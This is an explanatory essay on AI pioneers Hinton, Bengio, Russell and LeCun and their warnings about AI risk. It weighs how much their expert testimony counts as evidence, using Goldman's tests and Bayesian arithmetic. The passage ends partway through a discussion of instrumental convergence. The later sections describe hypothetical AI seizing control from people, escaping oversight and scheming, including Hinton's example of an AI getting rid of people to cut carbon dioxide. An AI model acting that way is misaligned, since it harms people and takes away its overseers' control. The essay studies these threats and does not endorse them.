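# Warnings from AI's pioneers: what the views of Hinton, Bengio and Russell add to the debate about AI risk

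## Who the pioneers are and when they began to warn

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell are computer scientists whose work shaped modern artificial intelligence (AI). Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT and most other current AI systems. Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have said publicly that AI could escape human control and might even end human life. Russell has said much the same since 2014, while LeCun thinks all three are wrong.

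The danger at issue is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It is only one of the pioneers' worries. In testimony printed in the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), Hinton listed divisive echo chambers, mass surveillance, phishing, new viruses and weapons that choose their own targets as short-term risks. He distinguished these from a "longer-term existential threat" posed by digital beings more intelligent than people. Sharon Burey, a senator at the same hearing, described existential risks as those "from which humanity cannot recover". A country can, by contrast, recover from a rigged election or a wave of unemployment, however bad.

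### Deep learning and the people who built it

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and is called "deep" when it has many layers. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer through connections of different strengths, which together determine what the network does. The network learns these strengths in training rather than having them set by hand. It receives an example, such as a photograph, and produces an answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, and every strength shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of these corrections, the network can recognise photographs that were not among its examples.

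Chatbots learn in the same way, but from text instead of photographs, and the right answer is the next word. Hinton explained to the senators that the network converts each word into thousands of features (a cat has whiskers, is a predator, can be a pet), lets the features of different words interact, and uses the result to predict the features of the next word. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but no one chooses the billions of connection strengths that hold the network's skills. This is part of why the builders can be unsure what they have built.

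Hinton took up neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them, according to Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. Most of the field at the time was trying to build intelligence out of logic and explicit rules, and the Hinton profile in National Academies' *New Heroes* (2026) calls the alternative "close to scientific heresy". Hinton's research on backpropagation helped show that multilayered networks could learn. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that broke records in image recognition. Google bought the company the three had started for $44 million. Hinton worked at Google for the next decade, and Sutskever became chief scientist of OpenAI. In 2024 Hinton won a Nobel Prize in physics, in part for the Boltzmann machine, a neural network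 that learns by methods taken from statistical physics.

Hinton, now in his late seventies and a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, spends much of his time warning about AI. In November 2026 he hosted the Hinton Lectures, three evenings in Toronto at which leading safety researchers address "a public audience", according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026). That year's lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that both Christiano and Hinton said the time left to make AI safe was shrinking fast.

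Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, did much of the work that brought neural networks to language. In 2003 he and colleagues published a network that predicted the next word from learned features of the preceding ones, an early form of the method Hinton described to the senators. In 2014 he and two co-authors published a paper on "attention", a way for a network to weigh which earlier words matter most at each step. Today's chatbots depend on it. CBS News (2026), in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, calls him the most cited computer scientist of all time. In response to the problem he warns about, he founded LawZero in 2025. He runs the Montreal non-profit, which aims to build AI that will not scheme against its users. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, according to Bengio (2026) in *If you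 prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an essay addressed to AI researchers.

LeCun spent a postdoctoral year with Hinton in Toronto and joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988. There he developed convolutional neural networks, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image. Fortune (2025) reports that his system for reading handwritten digits went into bank machines in the mid-1990s and at one point processed 10 to 20 percent of all cheques in the United States. The system was among the earliest commercial successes of neural networks. LeCun later spent twelve years at Meta, the owner of Facebook, first as founding director of its AI research laboratory and then as chief AI scientist.

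LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. It plans to build what he calls "world models", AI systems that understand physics and have a persistent memory, as Smith (2025) explained in Fortune. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Older articles that quote him on AI risk often identify him as a Meta employee. His opinion had not changed by October 2026, when he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

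Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made his name outside deep learning, with research on how a machine should reason and make decisions when its information and computing time are limited. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, first appeared in 1995, and more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*. The book covers the whole of AI, with neural networks as one method among many. His prizes include the Research Excellence Award of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence. He directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which does AI safety research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. His authority comes from his command of the whole field and from having worked on the safety problem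 for longer than Hinton or Bengio, rather than from an invention comparable to AlexNet.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

The worry is almost as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician the Turing Award is named after, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Russell presents his work as a reply to Turing. In the abstract of a lecture listed as UC Irvine's *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, he agrees that Turing had good reason to worry but argues that disaster is not inevitable.

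Russell went public in 2014, in a newspaper article written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In the short term its effects would depend on who controlled it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the question. The warning came far ahead of the technology. The achievements they could point to at the time were self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri.

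Russell was the only AI researcher of the four and had co-written the field's standard textbook. Yet in 2014 the Independent put Hawking's name in the headline, evidently because a famous physicist would interest more readers.

In the announcement of a Cambridge talk from about that time, published by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Russell acknowledged that some in mainstream AI dismissed such concerns, and he called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field". He continued to make his case in a book, *Human Compatible* (2019), and in a lecture to the field's main American conference, which he discussed in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020). In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021). Russell says he first used the term "alignment"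 in 2014 and now regrets it, because people take it to mean that a machine could match human wishes perfectly. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported this from an interview he gave to The Information.

Hinton's unease also goes back decades. He left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, and he has long opposed what he calls "robot soldiers". *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reported pessimistic remarks by Hinton about where AI might lead. Hinton continued his research nonetheless. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Metz reported this in 2023 and added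 that Hinton had stopped saying it.

### The turn of 2022 and 2023

Bengio dates his change of mind to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In a 2026 essay, he wrote that for years he had minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "motivated reasoning". He had told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find the fixes in time. After ChatGPT's release, he saw that the field was much further along than he had assumed, with no known way to control what it was heading towards, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risk. He wrote this account almost four years later, in an essay meant to persuade others to follow him, but his public acts fit it. By May 2023 he was telling the Financial Times that people might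 lose control of more advanced AI within the decade (Bove, 2023, *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race threatens*).

His first prominent step was to sign the pause letter. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed within days, including Bengio, Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The letter had over 27,000 signatures by early May, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. No laboratory announced a pause in response. A milder letter followed from 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial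 Intelligence, the field's academic society.

Hinton signed neither. He told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit his job. He gave notice in April 2023, and Metz broke the news in the New York Times on 1 May.

The story spread around the world as one of a scientist quitting to denounce his employer, and Hinton objected the same day. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he said Metz had implied that he left so that he could criticise Google. He said he had actually left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and that "Google has acted very responsibly". The two accounts differ only slightly, since Metz's article also gives the freedom to speak about risks as the reason. Hinton was probably reacting to the remark about not criticising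 companies while he worked for one. Still, the correction matters for judging him as a witness, because he accused Google of no misconduct and disclosed no secrets. Brown reports that two days later, at a conference in Massachusetts, Hinton gave two further reasons for leaving. He was 75, and he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

Around 2018 Hinton thought that networks trained on text handled language less well than people do. In 2022, as Google and OpenAI built much larger systems, he came to suspect that what happens inside them is in some ways "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain". He told Metz that a part of him regretted his life's work, but in the same week he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he did not really have regrets.

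On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signers held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. This time Hinton signed, as did Bengio, Russell and the heads of the three leading AI companies of the day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun signed neither appeal.

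| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | did not sign | signed |
| Bengio | signed | signed |
| Russell | signed | signed |
| LeCun | did not sign | did not sign |

Hinton's two entries differ partly because he had left Google in between. He also thought a halt was unrealistic. At the Massachusetts conference he said that stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries compete. The May statement did not call for a halt or any other specific measure, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. Its breadth made it easy to quote, but it does not show how much each signer was prepared to do about the risk.

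Within about six months of ChatGPT's release, two of the three deep-learning pioneers had joined Russell in telling the public that AI might destroy humanity. Hinton, Bengio and Russell could add to the debate in two ways. Their belief may be evidence that the danger is real, although LeCun, the third pioneer, knows the technology as well as they do and is not afraid of it. Their fame may also make the public and governments listen, even if their belief is poor evidence.

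## When an expert's opinion counts as evidence

Hardly anyone who hears Hinton's warning can check it. They would need to know how large neural networks behave in training, what might lead a very capable system to pursue aims nobody gave it, and whether any known method would prevent this. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed four ways a layperson may fall short of an expert. The layperson has not done the research behind the claim, lacks the competence to do it (and may lack the talent to acquire it), cannot judge how good the expert's evidence is, and perhaps cannot even understand it. Hardwig gave his own belief in relativity as an example, since he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that supported the theory.

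Hardwig concluded that a rational person in this position should usually defer, because people who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts defer too. Hardwig described a particle-physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He accepted that a layperson could refuse to defer to an expert who had an interest in the outcome, was lying or was covering for colleagues. But he thought that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson can only suspend judgment or choose a side on non-rational grounds. LeCun disagrees with the other pioneers, so on this view most people would have no rational way to choose a side on AI risk.

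### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought laypeople could do better. Someone who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, named five places to look:

- **Arguments:** how well each expert supports the claim and answers the other side.
- **Credentials:** how other authorities rate the expert's competence, for instance through degrees and posts.
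- **Record:** how often the expert has been right before.
- **Interests:** what the expert stands to gain or lose by taking a side, and any other source of bias.
- **Agreement:** how many other experts take the same view, and how independently they reached it.

The next five sections apply these tests to the pioneers in this order.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best of the five kinds of evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can judge later. His example was an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2001 only someone with special knowledge could say whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it does. A person who is repeatedly right about such predictions must know something that others do not. Nobody can ever check a prediction of human extinction in this way, so a listener has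 to judge the pioneers by their more modest predictions.

### Whether testimony is evidence at all

Hardwig also held that an expert's word gives a layperson a good reason to believe something but is no evidence that it is true. He thought the evidence is in the expert's research and gets no stronger when a layperson hears about it. If he is right, Hinton's support adds nothing to the case for existential risk.

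In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) replies to Hardwig that if testimony is not evidence, then experts often have no evidence either, because scientists take most of what they know from other scientists. A layperson would then have little ground for assuming that experts have evidence.

Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, gives a more formal answer. In the Bayesian view, which treats belief as a matter of degree, something is evidence for a claim if learning it should raise the probability a person gives to the claim. Moretti applies a theorem showing that an expert's statement is evidence in this sense when three conditions hold:

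1. The statement makes it more probable that the expert has strong evidence.
2. The existence of that strong evidence makes the claim more probable.
3. For a listener who already knows whether the expert has strong evidence, the statement does not make the claim less probable.

In *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, Roche uses a card example to show why the third condition is necessary. John looks at a card drawn from a full pack, and someone else learns only that it is black. This makes it more probable that John has seen the ace of spades, which would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. Yet the chance of an ace is 1 in 13 whether or not the card is black. If the card is not the ace of spades, its being black makes an ace less probable, because only 1 of the other 25 black cards is an ace, compared with 3 of the other 51 cards in the pack. The two effects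 cancel out. Ordinary testimony is different, since a trusted colleague's belief that a meeting is at 3:30 today, despite an email giving another time, makes 3:30 more probable.

Moretti excludes predictions that affect whether they come true, such as a leading economist's forecast of a falling stock market, which can make investors sell. A warning about AI may instead reduce the chance of what it predicts. If Hinton persuades governments to control the technology, catastrophe becomes less likely. A listener can avoid this problem by asking how dangerous AI would be if nobody took new precautions.

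### What a warning does to the odds

If testimony is evidence, the next question is how much it should change a listener's mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

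The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. A listener initially gives a 5 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 19, to the claim that the risk is serious, meaning that AI would probably escape human control if nobody took new precautions. A pioneer then issues a warning, which is three times as likely if the risk is serious as if it is not. The listener's odds rise to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 percent. The effect of a second warning depends on whether the second pioneer reached the conclusion independently.

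| What the listener learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One pioneer warns | 3 | 3 to 19 | about 14% |
| A second warns, fully independently | 3 | 9 to 19 | about 32% |
| Or: the second mostly shares the first one's reasoning | 1.3 | 3.9 to 19 | about 17% |
| After the overlapping warnings, a third pioneer denies the risk | 0.4 | 1.56 to 19 | about 8% |

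After two warnings and a denial, the listener's probability has risen from 5 percent to about 8 percent. If the two warnings had been independent, it would have risen to about 16 percent, even with the same denial.

The starting point is an assumption, and people disagree widely about it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, differ from specialists by a factor of about ten on the risk. Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same testimony and remain far apart. In the example, a listener who starts at 1 percent ends at about 1.6 percent, and one who starts at 20 percent ends at 28 percent.

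The ratio of 3 would be right if, for example, the pioneer had a 60 percent chance of warning when the risk is serious and a 20 percent chance when it is not. The 20 percent includes both sincere mistakes and warnings made out of self-interest. A ratio this high assumes that the pioneer has studied the danger and would probably have noticed if it were not real, which is a lot to assume of AI researchers in general. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Someone who has never thought about how a system might escape control could be just as likely to warn whether or not the risk is serious, which would make the ratio 1 and the warning worthless as evidence.

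A warning also has to be unexpected to count as evidence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats experts signing letters and quitting their jobs as evidence for AI risk if the listener did not expect them to. Russell's signature on the two letters of 2023 should hardly have changed the mind of anyone who knew what he had been saying since 2014. Hinton's was more surprising. His later interviews add little to the first if they repeat the same opinion.

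### When experts echo one another

The drop from 3 to 1.3 follows from a piece of probability theory in Goldman's article. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is the product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

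The ratio on the left measures the evidence from X's opinion alone, and the one on the right measures what Y's opinion adds. Goldman imagined a guru with followers who believe whatever the guru believes. A follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio on the right is 1 ÷ 1, and even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

If Y agrees with X only 40 percent of the time, but is equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is still 1. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that Y would have been more likely to dissent if X had been mistaken. In the worked example, the second pioneer might have a 65 percent chance of agreeing if the first is right and a 50 percent chance if the first is wrong, which gives a ratio of 1.3.

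Goldman described two ways in which a second person who agrees with the first can add evidence. The second person may reach the conclusion independently, like another eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or they may listen to the first person's reasons, look hard for flaws the first person missed, and find none.

Russell's warning is the most independent of the three. He gave it nine years before Hinton left Google, when the systems that later alarmed Hinton and Bengio did not exist. Hinton's and Bengio's views are much less independent of each other. They work in the same field, and both changed their minds because of the language models of 2022. If those models gave a misleading impression of where the technology was heading, they could have misled both men. But Bengio says he had resisted his colleagues' arguments for years. His agreement therefore adds some evidence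 of its own, since a person who resists an argument before accepting it has had some chance to find what is wrong with it.

Goldman disagreed with a suggestion from the philosopher John Pollock that experts be treated as independent until somebody shows otherwise. Even when neither of two specialists has influenced the other directly, a third person in the field has very often influenced both.

Experts' combined opinions can carry much less information when their errors are correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources, each estimating a quantity with some error, is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If all the sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation, r, then n sources are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With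 a correlation of 0.5, four experts are worth 1.6 independent experts, and a hundred are worth slightly less than two.

Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question about existential risk. The middle 90 percent of their estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower spread than among human experts. The models had probably learned from much the same writing. If so, their agreement mostly reflects their common training and should not count as 241 separate opinions.

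A denial needs the same scrutiny. The ratio of 0.4 means that, even after two colleagues have warned of the risk, the third pioneer is two and a half times as likely to deny it when it is not serious as when it is. If the third pioneer would have denied the risk whether or not it was serious, the ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate should stay at 17 percent.

### Choosing experts after they have spoken

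This arithmetic assumes the listener chose whom to ask before knowing what they would say. In practice, people who want to make a case often look for an expert who already agrees with them. American courts have long had this problem. *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution*, a legal study of expert testimony, describes how lawyers "shop" for experts from a large pool of qualified people. The jury then hears an unrepresentative selection of expert opinion, even if each witness is honest, competent and unbiased.

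Suppose a campaigner searches ten equally qualified experts for one who will warn of a risk. Each expert has, independently, a 60 percent chance of warning if the risk is serious and a 20 percent chance if it is not. The campaigner will almost certainly find a warning if the risk is serious, but will also find one 89 percent of the time if it is not. For a listener who learns only that the search succeeded, the result is about 1.12 times as likely if the risk is serious as if it is not. The ratio would be 3 for a warning from a single expert chosen without regard to their view. The campaigner's warning should therefore raise a 5 percent probability of serious risk to less than 6 percent. A company that searches for a reassuring professor distorts the evidence in the same way.

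One can avoid this by choosing experts by a rule that ignores their opinions on the question. The 2018 Turing Award is a fairly good rule, because the judges picked its three winners for their research, years before the public dispute. Anyone who cites the winners' opinions then has to report that two warn of the danger and one denies it. Russell was not a winner, and adding him because he warns would be a mistake unless other people of similar standing outside deep learning are added too, whatever they think.

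### When the argument replaces the expert

A listener who can examine an expert's reasons may not need the expert's authority. In the blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), one of the earliest writers on AI risk, imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. Anyone would trust the geologist more. But if both then present full and equally good technical cases, the references check out, and the listener can follow everything, the geologist's advantage almost disappears.

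The reasoning has four steps:

1. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments and evidence for it.
2. Experts come across these arguments and evidence, and change their opinions accordingly.
3. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that the claim is true only because it is a sign that good arguments exist.
4. A listener who already has those arguments, and can judge them, learns nothing more from the sign.

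In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument). Statisticians say that the argument "screens off" the expert's belief.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90 percent of the time when it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability of slippery pavement at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 percent, whether or not they also know that it is night. Likewise, an expert's authority is evidence only that a good argument exists, and it adds nothing for someone who already knows the argument.

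Most listeners fail at the fourth step. Yudkowsky assumed a listener who knows enough to follow the technical case, and admitted that without that knowledge the arguments are "just impressive noises". He also thought that an expert's authority should still count a little even with a competent listener, because a better expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and because some steps rest on intuitions that take decades of experience to acquire. He said he would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability slightly more than himself, even if both made the same statement.

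The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that full technical cases are rare outside a few fields. Experts often present only a small part of what convinced them. If Hinton's opinion rests partly on fifty years of working with neural networks, he cannot convey all of that experience in an interview, so his opinion may be evidence beyond the reasons he gives. Yudkowsky agreed that full cases are rare but replied that people usually give authority too much weight when they can partly evaluate the arguments.

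A commenter who returned to the post in 2024 thought the opposite error had become common. In the commenter's view, many people now distrust experts, believe they can follow technical disputes when they cannot, and get confused when a skilled crank debates a specialist who explains things badly. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check may miss it. This is also a problem for Goldman's suggestion that a layperson who cannot judge the arguments might still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman warned that well-coached speakers can look better informed than they are.

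Laypeople can judge part of the case for AI risk. Anyone can consider whether people could control something much more intelligent than themselves, and on that question the pioneers' reasons should count for more than their prizes. Few people can judge whether present training methods are likely to produce such a system, or what its internal workings would reveal, so most still depend on the pioneers or their critics for those questions.

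### Why anyone should care what Hinton thinks

In October 2024, when Hinton won the Nobel Prize, a user of LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debating AI risk, asked *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) The user had barely changed any opinion because of Hinton or LeCun, and guessed that people cited Hinton only because his name impressed the public and the powerful. That would explain why activists seemed to care about him more than researchers did.

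Several replies agreed. One said that Hinton's worry was mostly useful for reaching elites and should not much move a person with a detailed understanding of the problem. Another thought it had no bearing on the arguments themselves, since Hinton's case, as far as the commenter had seen, was that a machine much smarter than people might go badly if nobody knew how to control it. Forum members had known that argument for years and could judge it directly, so his authority gave them no further evidence.

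Another commenter took Hinton's worry as evidence that concern about AI risk "isn't silly", but not that it is correct. Most critics the commenter had met dismissed the concern without arguing against it, attributing it to nerds who think AI is magic or businessmen promoting their investments. Such explanations fit badly with someone who is very intelligent, has deep technical knowledge, seems otherwise sane and has no obvious stake in frightening people. The commenter conceded that Hinton probably owned Google shares but did not find that a convincing explanation for his worry.

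One serious scientist who believes in the danger is enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist does. Showing that the danger is real takes evidence about the danger itself, since brilliant people have often been wrong. But learning that such a scientist exists can matter a great deal to someone who had ignored the subject because it seemed to have no respectable believers. Suppose this person starts by putting the chance of losing control of the future at one in a thousand, and judges Hinton's warning three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The chance rises only to about three in a thousand, but that is more than enough reason to find out what Hinton's arguments are.

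## The arguments the pioneers give

Hinton, Russell and Bengio reach much the same conclusion from different starting points. Hinton starts with how digital networks learn, and Russell with a machine that pursues the wrong objective. Bengio starts with the training methods and the competition that produce AI that can act on its own. Some of their premises rest on knowledge of neural networks, while others are about goals, institutions or minds. The words in brackets after each premise show which kind it is.

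### Hinton on digital and biological learning

Hinton makes his case mostly in talks and interviews. Put in order, it has six premises:

1. Identical copies of a digital network can learn from different data and pool what they learn. (networks)
2. Backpropagation may be a better way of learning than the brain's. (networks)
3. Language models understand what they say in much the way people do. (minds)
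4. AI will therefore probably become more intelligent than people. (networks and minds)
5. An AI with a goal will set itself subgoals, and gaining control helps with almost any goal. (goals)
6. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. (minds)

He concludes that people may lose control of AI and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it.

The point about copies follows from the fact that a digital network is a list of numbers, so engineers can run the same network on thousands of computers at once. Each copy reads different text and calculates how every connection should change. The computers average these changes and apply the result to every copy. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.500. A copy reading law reports calculates that it should rise by 0.020, and a copy reading medical journals calculates that it should fall by 0.010. The average is a rise of 0.005, so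 the connection moves to 0.505 in both copies. After many rounds, each copy has learned from both sets of texts, although it has read only one. Bengio makes the same point in his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* and notes that engineers already train very large networks this way.

People cannot share what they learn by averaging changes in connection strengths, as copies of a neural network can, because no two brains have the same wiring and a connection strength from one would mean nothing in another. They have to use language, which is much slower. If a network has a trillion connections and each change is stored as a 16-bit number, each copy contributes 16 trillion bits to a single round of averaging. At about 100 bits per sentence, that is 160 billion sentences, which would take a person speaking one sentence every five seconds about 25,000 years.

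That figure overstates the machine's advantage because it counts bits of storage, not knowledge. Many of the changes are tiny or redundant, and engineers have compressed them several hundredfold with little loss. Dividing by 500 still leaves about 50 years of uninterrupted talk. A sentence can also be more useful than its bit count suggests. Someone who knows the town can replan a whole journey after hearing "the bridge is closed". Even with these corrections, Hinton's comparison still explains how a network can absorb more experience than anyone could in a lifetime, though not how well the network will reason with it.

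His claim about backpropagation is more tentative. In his last years at Google, Hinton looked for learning procedures that a brain could plausibly use. They worked in small networks but fell behind backpropagation in large ones, and he began to suspect that the brain's method was worse. He also pointed to GPT-4, the leading model when he changed his mind. He estimated that it had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain, yet held thousands of times more facts than any one person.

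| | Human brain | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | about 100 trillion | about 1 trillion (Hinton's estimate for GPT-4) |
| Power | 12 to 20 watts | about a million watts for a training cluster of 10,000 chips |
| Words encountered | around 100 million by the early teens | trillions |
| Way of passing on knowledge | speech and writing | copying and averaging connection strengths |

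The model holds far more knowledge per connection, but the brain learns more from each example. A model that has read at least ten thousand times as much text as a teenager ought to know thousands of times more facts, even if its way of learning is no better. The brain also uses many of its connections for seeing and moving, which a count of facts leaves out. Bengio adds that evolution gave brains useful built-in assumptions that artificial networks lack. Hinton may be right about backpropagation, but these numbers do not establish it. His conclusion does not depend on that claim, since a less efficient learner with enough data and electricity could still overtake people.

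### Hinton's account of understanding

Hinton gives the third premise a great deal of weight, and he spent most of his opening statement at the Senate of Canada hearing on it. He compared words to LEGO blocks with flexible shapes, each with hands that have to fit into the gloves of other words. Understanding a sentence, he said, means adjusting the shapes until everything fits, and brains and chatbots both do this. Once people accept that, he told the senators, "things become much more scary".

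The economist Tyler Cowen attacked this view in a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* He was responding to a New Statesman interview in which Hinton was asked for the strongest argument against his own position. Hinton answered that LeCun thought the position was rubbish, and that the disagreement came down to whether ChatGPT understands what it says. LeCun held that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. Hinton replied that, by this standard, astrophysicists could not understand black holes, because they cannot act on them. He also denied that people have an "inner theatre" in which they watch their own thoughts. On his account, people and machines both do nothing more than take in data and update what they know.

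Cowen thought this plainly wrong and insisted that some kind of inner theatre exists, even if people poorly understand how it works. He also quoted the science writer Philip Ball, who was taken aback by Hinton's "simplistic" comments. Ball took Hinton to believe that deep learning differs from the human mind only in scale, and objected that cognitive scientists do not think about human cognition this way.

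Cowen then asked why the argument about risk should need any of this, since dangerous AI is no harder to imagine if AI differs deeply from the human mind. He thought Hinton's view oddly counted against Hinton's own warning.

He is right about this, because "understanding" can mean either inner experience, such as what it is like to picture a sunny picnic, or competence, which is representing the world well enough to predict it and plan in it. Only competence matters for the risk. A chess program beats its opponent whether or not it experiences anything. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, states explicitly that nothing in the argument depends on AI systems having subjective experiences.

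Hinton's claims about understanding are a reply to people who think that language models only perform a statistical trick and will soon reach their limits. But evidence of what the models can do is a better reply than a theory of the mind. LeCun's objection is also partly about competence, since a system with no grasp of the physical world might plan badly in it. Someone who rejects everything Hinton says about the inner theatre still has to deal with the rest of his case. The episode does count against him on the first of Goldman's tests, the quality of an expert's arguments, because he told an interviewer that the whole question depended on a premise his conclusion doesn't need.

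### Subgoals and control

The half of Hinton's case about control draws little on his research. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported an example that Hinton gave the Atlantic in September. A moderately intelligent AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But Hinton thinks that even a benevolent AI much smarter than people would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

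The underlying idea, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims. An AI that runs a delivery business and one that looks for cancer drugs could both do more with extra money and computers and fewer interruptions. LeCun rejects the idea that such aims would lead AI to dominate people.

Even if control would help with a goal, an AI may not seek it. A person who goes out for milk does not try to take over the dairy, because that would be a great deal of trouble for a pint and the person cares about other things too. An AI would seek control only if it planned far enough ahead, if control was worth the trouble, and if nothing in its training weighed against it. Hinton worries about the last condition. He says the main concern of these systems at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them",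 not human well-being.

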